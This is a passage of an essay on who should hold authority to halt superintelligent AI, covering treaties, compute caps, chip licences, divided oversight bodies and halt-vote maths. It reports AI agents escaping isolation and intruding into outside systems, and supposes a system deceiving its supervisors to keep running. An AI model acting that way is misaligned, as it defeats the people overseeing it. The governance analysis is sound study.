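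The company in the "Eliezer plan" would create a singleton by winning the race. Bostrom had written in 2005 that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up. Such a company would have power over everyone else's AI without any recognised right to that power. Bostrom also argued that a singleton set up in advance could share the benefits more equally, which is a reason to found an international institution before any company gets that far ahead.

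A joint laboratory would own the systems it built, so its governing council could order a shutdown without first having to compel a company. CERN shows how such a council can work, with one vote for each member state and a simple majority for most decisions. But CERN has never had to stop anyone else from building a particle collider. A joint AI laboratory would need a ban on outside work, because otherwise countries or companies could build rival systems and the race would continue between them and the laboratory. Aguirre describes a proposal called *A Narrow Path* that combines the two. It would put all frontier development under a single international entity and have strong institutions enforce outright prohibitions. He endorses it but expects it to need more political will than his own plan.

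Merging the laboratories would also end the competition between them. In OpenAI's November post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

### A treaty to ban superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the non-profit ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. He proposed in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that the United States ban it at home and work with other countries on an international agreement. Each member would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its territory. If someone outside the group tried, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between their intelligence services.

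Miotti thinks members could verify the ban because so few companies make the equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city, which makes them hard to hide. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

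In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti wrote in September that a ban "does not mean a global regulator". He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else from building it. This is looser than the arrangement in *A Narrow Path*, which he helped write two years earlier.

A coalition is easier to start than an institution, but it leaves open who decides whether a given system counts as superintelligent. If the United States said that a Chinese system was superintelligent and China denied it, they would have no common judge to settle the dispute. Countries outside the coalition would also not have recognised its authority, though it might well have the power to stop them.

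### Caps on computing power

Aguirre reduces the problem of definition by limiting computation, which engineers can count in FLOP (floating-point operations, a type of arithmetic operation). He would have every country that hosts AI systems cap the total computation that goes into any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of a running model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, no trained system had reached the cap on total computation, and he expected governments to adjust it as they learned more.

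The chips would help to enforce the caps. A chip could show roughly where it is by replying to signed messages from a station. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply reaches the station within a thousandth of a second of the message being sent is at most 150 kilometres away. Chips could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.

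The chips could also work only under short licences. After a set amount of computation, a chip would stop unless it received new permission from what Aguirre calls a governor. The governor would shut a system down by withholding permission. This would let a regulator carry out its own shutdown order, as long as the system had not moved to unlicensed chips or learned to forge the permission.

By default, the company that sells the chips would be the governor, so a few firms such as Nvidia would control whether much of the world's AI can run. Aguirre thinks other arrangements are possible, and suggests that chips could require permission from any N of M governors, so that several parties share the decision.

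Aguirre does not think this needs a global body. At a minimum, the United States and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence. They and other countries would then agree on common limits, and each government could enforce them on its own territory.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Who decides | By what vote | What they may order | How they enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
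| OpenAI's inspectorate | An international authority | Not specified | Inspections, audits, safety tests, limits on deployment, security measures | Tracking of computing power and energy; no penalty specified |
| Joint laboratory | A consortium of laboratories or countries | Not specified; CERN mostly uses simple majorities | Anything concerning its own systems | Ownership of the systems; needs a ban on outside work |
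| Miotti's treaty | Governments in a coalition | None; each government acts at home | No development of superintelligence | Export controls, sanctions, intelligence cooperation, deterrence |
| Aguirre's compute caps | Governments of the countries that host AI systems | None for the caps; licences could need N of M governors | Limits on total computation and speed | National law, chip makers' cooperation, locks in the chips |

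Only the inspectorate and the joint laboratory would create a new international institution, and neither proposal includes a voting rule. Miotti and Aguirre want governments to accept common limits but would leave final authority with each government. Their plans might prevent superintelligence, but they would not create a single institution to govern it.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under a single international authority. The plan began with a group of State Department advisers led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They reported in March that inspection alone would fail. As long as countries ran their own uranium mines and processing plants, each would be tempted to use them to make weapons, and inspectors would struggle to keep up. The advisers wanted an international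 authority to control the dangerous work itself. If a country then seized a plant on its soil, everyone else would have a clear warning.

President Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a stricter version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

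Countries that broke the rules would face penalties. Under the UN Charter, any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked such a penalty, including one against itself. Baruch insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Dean Acheson, the State Department official who had overseen the earlier report, thought removing the veto added little, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule.

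Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's main proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

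The veto was only one reason the plan failed. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in any body where the United States had more allies, and it would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. It was also already working on its own bomb. The Americans made themselves harder to trust by testing two bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first, and the same problem would arise if the country with the most capable AI had to stop before it could check what its rivals were doing.

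The IAEA, founded in 1957, resembles the kind of inspectorate that Lilienthal's group had considered too weak. An AI agency modelled on it would copy the arrangement governments could agree on after the stronger plan had failed. A joint laboratory with a ban on outside work would be closer to that stronger plan.

Aguirre's licences would change the effect of a veto. Under the Charter, a veto could protect a country that broke the rules, because the Council had to agree before it could act. A licensed chip stops unless the governors agree to let it continue. If five governments must all sign, any one of them can stop the system. If only three of the five must sign, stopping it takes three refusals. In general, if N of M governments must sign, it takes M − N + 1 refusals. A government could abuse this to switch off a rival's systems, so countries would have good reason to be wary of buying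 such chips.

### Could governments agree in time?

Miotti concedes that tension between the US and China is high and that the US government has little interest in international cooperation. He replies that people were equally pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, four more than the non-proliferation treaty recognises. Miotti believes that a single superintelligent system could threaten everyone, so a ban on superintelligence that worked no better than that treaty would fail by his own standard.

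His better reply is that no country has an interest in building a technology that could overpower its own security forces. Unlike a bomb, an uncontrollable AI would not serve the government that owned it. Governments that accepted this would have a reason to keep to a ban even if they distrusted each other. But a government that expects to control superintelligence will see it as an enormous military advantage and suspect that its rivals do too. Whether a ban is feasible therefore depends largely on whether governments come to believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable.

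Altman and his colleagues argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Aguirre disagrees, because a few companies control the supply of chips and regulators could monitor large clusters without seeing anyone's data or models. OpenAI's own proposal partly supports him, because if an inspectorate could find every project above a threshold by tracking computing power and electricity, governments could use the same methods to enforce a ban. A ban would still be harder to enforce, since developers would have more reason to hide than if an inspector might approve their work.

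These methods may not work for long. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved at that rate, then after five years a developer could match a system at the 10²⁷ cap with about 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which Aguirre's reporting duty only begins. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered much smaller projects. Aguirre accepts this and sees the caps as a way to gain time. Miotti also warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

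Governments have been slow to build such institutions. The IAEA opened twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and countries did not sign the non-proliferation treaty until 1968. At a 2026 summit in India, Altman said that early forms of superintelligence could arrive within a couple of years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. Aguirre proposes starting with national law rather than waiting for a treaty. This is probably the only way to act in time, though it would leave each government with the final say at first.

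Companies also disagree about much weaker bodies. Infobae reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning an industry standards authority modelled on the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. An international authority would face the same objection from countries that had not yet built their own advanced AI.

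### Is such an authority necessary?

A reply to Miotti, also in Persuasion, accepts that governments should set standards for powerful AI but rejects his reasons for a ban. It argues that intelligence comes in many forms and is no more measurable than beauty, so it makes little sense to speak of machines exceeding human intelligence. It also argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible, since almost every real process eventually stops improving, and that machines will not develop goals of their own. A ban might also lead to deaths by blocking systems that could design vaccines or help with other threats to humanity.

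Measurement is a problem for a treaty that bans "superintelligence" without defining it, but less of one for Aguirre's proposal, which caps computation. OpenAI's leaders have suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress. Neither computation nor perplexity measures danger directly, but regulators often rely on rough substitutes. For example, they limit drivers' blood alcohol because they can't measure how badly someone will drive.

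The argument about self-improvement shows only that progress must stop somewhere. It could stop well above human ability, and Aguirre sees no barrier at the human level. As for AI systems' goals, Infobae reports that AI agents broke into several outside systems in 2026, including the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had explicitly told them to. This is some evidence that AI systems can act in ways their developers did not intend, but it is far from showing that they would turn against humanity. People who think the danger is remote can reasonably prefer ordinary national regulation. Even those who think it is serious have to weigh it against the loss of beneficial systems, because an institution with the power to prohibit superintelligence could keep the ban in place for longer than necessary.

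Bostrom, who thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, raises a different worry. When one state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to countries that do better. If a singleton went wrong, through bad judgement or because someone had seized it, none of these remedies would exist. Better surveillance might also make the singleton permanent. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the risk by preserving a variety of societies within itself. But if nothing outside the singleton could hold it to that policy, it could abandon the policy, just as Bodin's prince could always change his own laws.

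## The case for dividing authority among many institutions

Defenders of divided authority would avoid the dangers of a singleton by keeping several bodies in place, each able to refuse the others.

In the shutdown case, dividing authority could prevent any one official from seizing the system or keeping it running in secret, but it could also prevent anyone from stopping it quickly.

### Madison's compound republic

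*The Federalist* is a series of 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. In essay 47 Madison calls the gathering of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if the holders are elected. He then argues that limits written into a constitution, which he calls "parchment barriers", are not enough. Virginia and Pennsylvania had such limits, and their legislatures had taken over the other branches' powers anyway.

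Madison's remedy, in essay 51, is to give the people who run each branch the means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A president who wants to protect his office will veto a bill that weakens it. Madison calls the United States a compound republic because it divides power first between the states and the union, and then among the branches of each.

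By this reasoning, a law that lets a court review the regulator's shutdown order gives little protection if the court has to rely on the company's account of what the system is doing. The court would need its own engineers, direct access to the system's records and a budget the regulator could not cut.

Someone must still decide where the states' powers stop and the union's begin. Madison admits this in essay 39, where he says that a federal tribunal is "clearly essential to prevent an appeal to the sword". Hobbes gives the same reason for having a sovereign. But as Hamilton points out in essay 78, the courts control neither the army nor the money, and depend on the executive even to enforce their judgments.

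In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over tape recordings that incriminated him. He obeyed, although he commanded the armed forces and the judges had no troops, and he resigned about two weeks later. Congress was already preparing to impeach him, and defying the Court would have made his removal more likely. The case counts against Hobbes's view that a court without force of its own would be useless.

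The same system failed over slavery. In 1857 the Supreme Court tried to settle whether Congress could ban slavery in the western territories, and its ruling made the conflict worse. Eleven states left the union in 1860 and 1861, and a war that killed more than 600,000 people established that states could not secede. A court with the final say but no soldiers seems to work as long as the losing side would rather accept a ruling than break up the system.

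### The Holy Roman Empire

The Holy Roman Empire, an older case of divided authority, covered most of German-speaking Europe and lasted more than eight centuries, by the usual count from 962. Madison and Hamilton thought poorly of it, though. Federalist No. 19 calls it a "nerveless body" that could not control its own members.

After the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained some 300 territories. A small group of princes, the electors, chose the emperor, and he could not make laws for the empire without its Diet, an assembly of electors, other princes and cities. On religious questions the Catholic and Protestant members met separately and had to reach an agreement, so neither side could outvote the other. Two supreme courts had overlapping jurisdiction, and no ordinary court stood above both.

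This arrangement could remove a ruler. In the early eighteenth century Duke Karl Leopold of Mecklenburg-Schwerin taxed his nobles without their consent to pay for an army. They complained to one of the two courts, which ruled against him. In 1719 troops from Hanover and a neighbouring duchy invaded to enforce the ruling, and in 1728 the court handed the duke's government to his brother. Hanover then kept several districts for decades as security for its expenses, so enforcement by neighbours was partly self-interested.

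It worked much less well against a strong member. Frederick II of Prussia invaded Saxony in 1756. The Diet voted for military action against him, but in November 1757 he routed the empire's army and its French allies at Rossbach.

The jurist Samuel Pufendorf wrote the most famous criticism of the Holy Roman Empire in 1667, under an Italian pseudonym. He called it an irregular body, "like a monster", because it fitted none of the recognised forms of state. The emperor could not command the princes as a monarch would, but they owed him an allegiance that members of a league do not owe one another. Pufendorf also rejected Bodin's view that the empire was an aristocracy. He thought the irregularity did harm, because the emperor would always be trying to become a real monarch while the princes tried to become fully independent.

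A state can be hard to classify and still settle disputes. Pufendorf's second complaint is more serious, because if every party is trying to escape a division of authority, its survival will depend on their relative strength. The empire could discipline Mecklenburg because the duke's neighbours were stronger than he was. A company with the world's only superintelligent system might, like Prussia, be too strong to discipline.

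### Many centres of decision

The political scientist Vincent Ostrom turned Madison's design into a general theory. In 1961 he, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as "polycentric", meaning that they had many formally independent centres of decision. Reformers at the time saw the overlapping cities, counties, school boards and water districts as chaos and wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that these bodies could work as a system if they competed, made contracts with one another and took their conflicts to court. Ostrom later wrote a book on *The Federalist* called *The Political Theory of a Compound Republic*.

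In the early 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her co-workers tested whether merging police forces improved them. They compared small suburban forces around Indianapolis with the large city force, in otherwise similar neighbourhoods. People served by the small forces generally reported better service, at similar cost. Larger organisations did better at some specialised work, such as running crime laboratories. Ostrom concluded that the right size depends on the task, so a single merged force cannot be the right size for every task.

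In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin these unless a government or a private owner took charge. She found that some communities had avoided ruin for centuries by making their own rules, while others had failed. The lasting ones had clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, easy ways to settle disputes, and penalties that began small and rose with repeated offences. In the larger systems, local groups belonged to wider ones that handled problems too big for any one village.

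These communities learned from small violations. A farmer who takes water out of turn pays a small fine, and the canal keeps running, so the community can raise the fine later if it proves too low. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, people might not get the chance to make such a correction. Ostrom's findings are therefore more useful for the routine decisions that come before that point, such as audits, licences and responses to minor incidents, than for the final decision to halt.

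### Between anarchy and hierarchy

National governments, unlike police forces in Indiana, do not share a legislature and courts. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney argues that people need protection from both anarchy, where there is no government, and hierarchy, where nobody can restrain the government. He treats the founding of the United States as a high point of this tradition of thought, and he concludes that security now requires a world government based on mutual restraint.

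In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) argues that nuclear weapons have made anarchy between countries too dangerous to continue, and that its replacement need not be a world state. In the past, anarchy ended when one group conquered the others, but nuclear weapons have made it easy to destroy a rival and very hard to conquer one. Countries also have no outside enemy to unite against. He argues that the way out is for governments to accept increasingly binding restraints on one another while they shrink their arsenals and slow the process of using them. He has called such an order "negarchy" because its members negate one another's power.

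His interviewer mentions one idea from *Bounding Power*, in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons and release it only if certain conditions were met. Neither a government nor the agency could then launch the weapons alone. The equivalent for AI would be a system that runs only if its owner and an outside body both supply a key.

Governments could also restrain one another without agreeing on anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Each government judges for itself when a rival has gone too far, so the regime divides power without giving anyone authority. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum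 and Dung (2026) doubt that this deterrence would be reliable. They think cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they also think either country might take that risk if it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Deudney turned to superintelligence in "Bounding Superpowers" (2024), an essay with Devanshu Singh on public safety and republican constitutionalism. Rendall and colleagues quote its claim that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". In 2016 Deudney thought that the imbalance of force needed to create a world state was unlikely to return on Earth, but a superintelligence with such powers could bring it back. Whoever controlled the superintelligence would have no reason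 to accept restraints. Rendall and colleagues add that if nobody controlled it, the system itself could end up at the top of the hierarchy.

Mutual restraint would have to begin before anyone had a superintelligent AI. Madison's branches of government can check one another because none of them can defeat all the others. If the head of a government research programme already had a superintelligence that could defeat the army, no one could enforce a court order or an act of the legislature against that person. To prevent this, three bodies could each hold a key from the system's first day, with all three keys needed to use it, so that none of them ever controlled it alone.

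Neither companies nor the state should hold all the authority over superintelligent AI. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists*, which recommends Madison's methods for AI, distinguishes the danger of a company becoming too powerful to regulate from the danger of a government using a powerful model to crush opposition. Moving all the authority from a company to a ministry would only replace the first danger with the second.

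### Spreading the technology itself

Some writers want to divide both authority over AI and the capabilities that make that authority so valuable. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed this in *My techno-optimism* (2023) under the name d/acc, short for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and software that engineers can prove secure. If people can protect themselves easily, they need a powerful central protector less. Buterin's historical example is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult and helped small communities govern themselves.

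Vaccines and secure software take time to build and distribute, so in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) Buterin accepted that people would also have to slow dangerous work down if superintelligence were only a few years away. He suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. As under Aguirre's licences, each large AI chip would stop working without fresh permission. Three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, would have to sign that permission every week.

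The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the bodies could not let one country's machines run and stop another's. This partly solves the problem that a government might use Aguirre's licences to switch off a rival's AI, because a government that withheld its signature would switch off its own AI too. But the bodies could not stop a single dangerous system without stopping everyone else's.

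*The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues for pluralism on strategic grounds, in response to many Americans' fear that sharing AI would help China. It argues that an authoritarian state will always be better at centralising, so a democracy should compete through an open and varied system that such a state cannot copy without losing control. The article makes an exception for capabilities that would help someone make a pathogen, which it would not give to unverified strangers. That exception is a large one for superintelligence, which could presumably help with pathogens and much else, and it requires someone to do the verifying.

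Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, bases his pluralism on a different idea of intelligence. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argued in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, religions and democracies can do things that no individual can. He thinks AI becomes dangerous when engineers separate it from people, because it then lacks the feedback that keeps a larger system stable. He praised Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that groups people's opinions into clusters and shows what opposed clusters have in common.

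The corporations and democracies Weyl discusses run on human labour, which limits what they can do without human cooperation. A superintelligent machine might not need that cooperation. Polis could help people agree on how much risk to accept, a question any shared authority over AI would eventually have to settle. But it gives nobody the right to order a halt, and reaching a consensus may take longer than engineers have in an emergency.

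There could also be several superintelligent systems, each checking the others. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* models a misaligned system that tries to take as much as it can from people. If people can flee to a rival system, it has to demand less to keep them. If they cannot flee, it still has a reason to leave them productive, because it depends on what they produce. Both results hold only if people produce something useful to the system that it could not get more easily another way. Even then, if nobody directed the competition, people could choose which system ruled them but would have no authority over any of them.

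### Three levels of rules

If AI agents are to do much of the supervising, somebody has to design the institutions they work in. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom's distinction between three kinds of rules. Operational rules govern daily activity, collective-choice rules determine who may make or change the operational rules and how, and constitutional rules determine who has authority over the collective-choice rules.

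For a superintelligent system, an operational rule might require technicians to cut its network connection if it starts copying itself. A collective-choice rule might let three of five supervisory bodies order a complete halt. Constitutional rules would determine who appoints the five bodies and who may change the three-vote threshold. A machine can apply the operational rule in milliseconds without taking authority away from anyone, as long as people keep control of the other two kinds of rules.

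Törnberg argues that humans should keep authority over the purposes AI agents serve and the risks they may take, and that these humans must answer to the people affected. Within those limits, agents could act without asking permission each time. He would separate the agents that produce work from those that judge it, and allow appeals to someone independent. Operators can copy or replace an agent at any moment, so punishing the agent achieves little. He would therefore hold an identifiable person or organisation responsible for it.

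His detailed example is scientific publishing. He runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents, which keeps a public log of its decisions. He proposes to test rules by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different institutions. Such experiments could show which voting rules catch more errors among present-day agents, but not whether governments would obey the same rules when their own security was at stake.

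### Five bodies and one switch

In a hypothetical example, five bodies supervise the same superintelligent system. Each votes to halt it with probability 0.8 if the system is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe. The bodies judge independently, so one body's mistake does not make another's more likely. Nobody has measured such probabilities, and these serve only to show how the voting rule changes the outcome.

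If n bodies each vote to halt with probability p, the chance that at least k of them do so comes from the binomial formula:

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bodies out of n. For at least three votes out of five on a dangerous system, the sum is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 0.942.

Suppose also that each body has a 0.05 probability of capture, again independently, and that captured bodies vote together. If a halt takes k votes, captors need k bodies to force a halt and 6 − k to block one.

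| Votes needed to halt | Chance of halting a dangerous system | Chance of halting a safe system | Chance captors can block a halt | Chance captors can force a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.9997 | 0.41 | 0.0000003 | 0.23 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.993 | 0.081 | 0.00003 | 0.023 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.942 | 0.0086 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.737 | 0.00046 | 0.023 | 0.00003 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.328 | 0.00001 | 0.23 | 0.0000003 |

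A single body would miss a dangerous system 20% of the time, wrongly halt a safe one 10% of the time and be captured 5% of the time. If a majority of five such bodies decided instead, these figures would drop to about 6%, 0.9% and 0.12%. On these assumptions, dividing authority reduces all three risks, even though none of the five is wiser or more honest than the single body.

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to halt a safe one. Suppose the system is dangerous on one in a hundred of the occasions when the question comes up. Lowering the threshold from three votes to two raises the chance of halting a dangerous system by 0.051 and the chance of halting a safe one by 0.073. Since safe occasions are 99 times as common, the change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous system is more than about 140 times as bad as halting a safe one. Lowering the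 threshold from two votes to one is worthwhile only if it is more than about 5,000 times as bad.

Someone who thinks a missed halt could mean human extinction might therefore want any single body to be able to stop the system. But the calculation leaves out people's tendency to switch off an alarm that often rings for no reason. Buterin's chips would stop if any one of three bodies refused to sign. Even if each body wrongly withheld its signature only one week in a hundred, the chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year would be about 79%, and governments would soon look for chips without the lock.

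Designers can reduce this tension by using different rules for different decisions. For example, any two bodies could be allowed to halt the system for three days, with a majority needed to extend the halt. Someone who had captured two bodies could then cause only a short interruption, while bodies with good evidence for a halt would have time to convince the others.

Dividing authority does not always delay a halt either. If one vote is enough, the system stops as soon as the first of the five bodies votes to halt it, which will often be sooner than a single regulator would act. Under majority rule, the system runs until the third body votes to halt it, and under a unanimity rule, it runs until the last one does.

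### When the bodies fail together

All these figures assume that the five bodies make errors independently. Suppose instead that they lack the staff to examine a superintelligent system themselves, and that each asks the same AI model whether the system is dangerous. If the model flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, and every body follows it, all five vote the same way. Under every voting rule, the chance of halting a dangerous system is then 0.8 and the chance of halting a safe one is 0.1, the same as if a single body used the model and decided alone.

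Even occasional dependence among the bodies makes capture much more likely. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten they are as independent as before, but in the tenth they all pass on the answer of a shared model, which someone has corrupted with probability 0.05. The chance that captors control a majority rises from about 0.0012 to 0.006, five times as high. About 0.005 of that comes from the shared model, so adding another twenty bodies that used the same model would hardly help.

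Buying models from different companies may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Törnberg warns that agreement among agents that share models or training data may be weak evidence that they are right.

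AI supervisors may also begin to cooperate with one another. Törnberg opens with the July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a test and weren't supervising other systems, but any plan to have AI systems check each other would have depended on the same isolation.

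The system under supervision is another shared cause of error for the five bodies. A superintelligent system with the goal of continuing to run would look for a deception that worked on as many of them as possible. If it deceived one body, it would then be more likely to deceive the others, whichever tools they used.

Törnberg's suggestions for AI reviewers would help here. The bodies would record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, use models from different operators and families, and keep a record of which model contributed to each judgment. They could also rely on different kinds of evidence. One might study the system's internal workings, another the electricity use and network traffic of the data centres, and another the results of the system's actions in the world. At least one might use no AI analysis at all. It would probably miss more, but it would not share the other bodies'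 mistakes, and in some cases that would be more useful than a slightly better version of the judgment they already had.

### Is the voting rule itself a single authority?

A follower of Austin could object that none of this divides final authority. The rule that three of the five may halt the system is a procedure for exercising authority, so final authority lies in that procedure. Five bodies that decide by majority look much like Dicey's Parliament, whose three parts together made up one sovereign. Someone must also be able to change the rule, and whoever can do that seems to have authority over all five.

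Austin himself treated the United States this way. The Constitution allows three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment, so he placed American sovereignty in the states' citizens, taken as one body.

Defenders of division can accept that final authority must lie somewhere, since the engineers at the data centre need to know whether an order is valid. But it can lie in a procedure, which has no aims of its own and can produce only the kinds of decision its rules provide for. Americans have amended their Constitution 27 times, usually by a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress followed by ratification in three quarters of the states. Nobody can use that process to command a regiment or order an arrest. Someone who wanted to take it over would have to win majorities in dozens of separate assemblies, whereas controlling the monarch may be enough to take over a monarchy.

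The amending process also needs no authority above it. Like Hart's rule of recognition, it is final because officials and citizens accept it.

The objection does expose a weakness. If three of the five bodies could change the voting rule as easily as they can order a halt, anyone who captured three of them could abolish the other two. Changing the rule should therefore take more than three votes, and perhaps the consent of legislatures that have no part in daily supervision. The technical controls need the same protection. If chips count the votes and one company can rewrite the software on all of them, that company can overrule the five bodies.

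## The case that humanity can stay sovereign with no institution in charge

If final authority can lie in a procedure, people may need to use that procedure only rarely, perhaps once in a generation, and leave officials to govern in between. Some theorists go further and argue that a people stays sovereign even when it has no agreed procedure for expressing its will.

This idea is attractive for governing superintelligence because it leaves no supreme office to capture. A small group or an AI system could take over a regulator or a joint laboratory, but humanity's right to decide does not belong to any one institution. If every institution that governed AI failed at once, people would still have the right to set up new ones.

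### Rousseau's sovereign and its government

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a people cannot give away its sovereignty or appoint representatives to exercise it. He thought a people could still appoint a government, by which he meant officials who carry out the laws and whom the people may replace.

Richard Tuck, in *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016), explains why Rousseau needed this distinction. In the ancient democracies, citizens met constantly and decided everything from constitutional questions to daily policy. Rousseau thought modern citizens had no time for this, and told the Genevans that they were "Merchants, Artisans, Bourgeois", always busy with work and profit. They could still be sovereign by voting only on fundamental laws. A government, which did not have to be democratic, could decide the rest, including whether to go to war.

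Rousseau also thought that well-informed citizens would decide best if they did not talk to one another first, because discussion produces factions. As Tuck points out, this removes an old objection to democracy in large countries, since citizens who only have to vote do not need to gather in one place. In 1772 Rousseau recommended the distinction between sovereign and government to Poland, whose citizens could never have all met.

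On this view, the people could stay sovereign even if officials made all the daily decisions about superintelligent AI, or left many of them to the AI. The people would vote only on fundamental questions, such as whether anyone may build a superintelligent system.

But Rousseau thought a people could be sovereign only if it had some means of acting. In book III of *The Social Contract* he requires regular assemblies, on dates set by law, that no official can cancel or postpone. At each one the citizens vote on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to keep the people running it. He treats their silence between assemblies as consent to the existing laws, but only because they could have repealed them. Rousseau therefore locates sovereignty in an assembly, although it is usually not in session. By his reasoning about silence, a lack of protest would not count as consent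 to a superintelligent system's decisions if people could no longer reverse them.

### Hobbes's sleeping people

In chapter 7 of *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes writes that a people that appoints a ruler "retains the supreme power no longer than there is a certain day and place" for its next meeting. Everyone must know the day and place, and anyone may attend. If a people has no such meeting set, its members may meet in rival factions or not at all. They are then, in his words, "a dissolute multitude", which can neither act nor have rights.

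He then imagines a people that elects a ruler for life or for a fixed term, and considers four arrangements it might make before it disperses. To apply these to AI, suppose humanity appoints a superintelligent system to run the world economy for ten years.

| When the people can meet again | What Hobbes concludes | The equivalent for a superintelligent administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Never arranged | The people has dissolved; the ruler is absolute and may choose a successor | Nobody has planned a review, and the system designs its own replacement |
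| On a set date after the ruler's time ends | The people keeps supreme power, and the ruler only has the use of it | A vote in the tenth year decides who or what takes over |
| On set dates during the ruler's term | The ruler is the people's chief officer, and the people may dismiss him early | A yearly vote can end the appointment at once |
| Only when the ruler calls a meeting | The people dissolves immediately, and the ruler is absolute | People can vote only if the system opens the polls |

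Hobbes compares the gap between the people's meetings to a king's sleep. A king who lends his power to a deputy for the night takes it back in the morning. But if he can wake only with the deputy's consent, he has lost both his power and his life. The ruler's promise to call a meeting makes no difference, because once the people has dissolved, there is nobody he owes it to.

The fourth arrangement could come about without anyone choosing it. If a superintelligent system came to run the communications networks, the power supply and vote counting, people could meet only with its cooperation. By this test they would no longer be sovereign, even if the system had allowed every vote so far.

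Hobbes adds that the gaps between meetings must be too short for anything to endanger the state, or else the people must let someone exercise supreme authority in the meantime. Eight billion people cannot vote every day, so if a superintelligent system could do irreversible harm within a day, they would need an officer with the power to stop it. They could remain sovereign over that officer by continuing to hold their own meetings.

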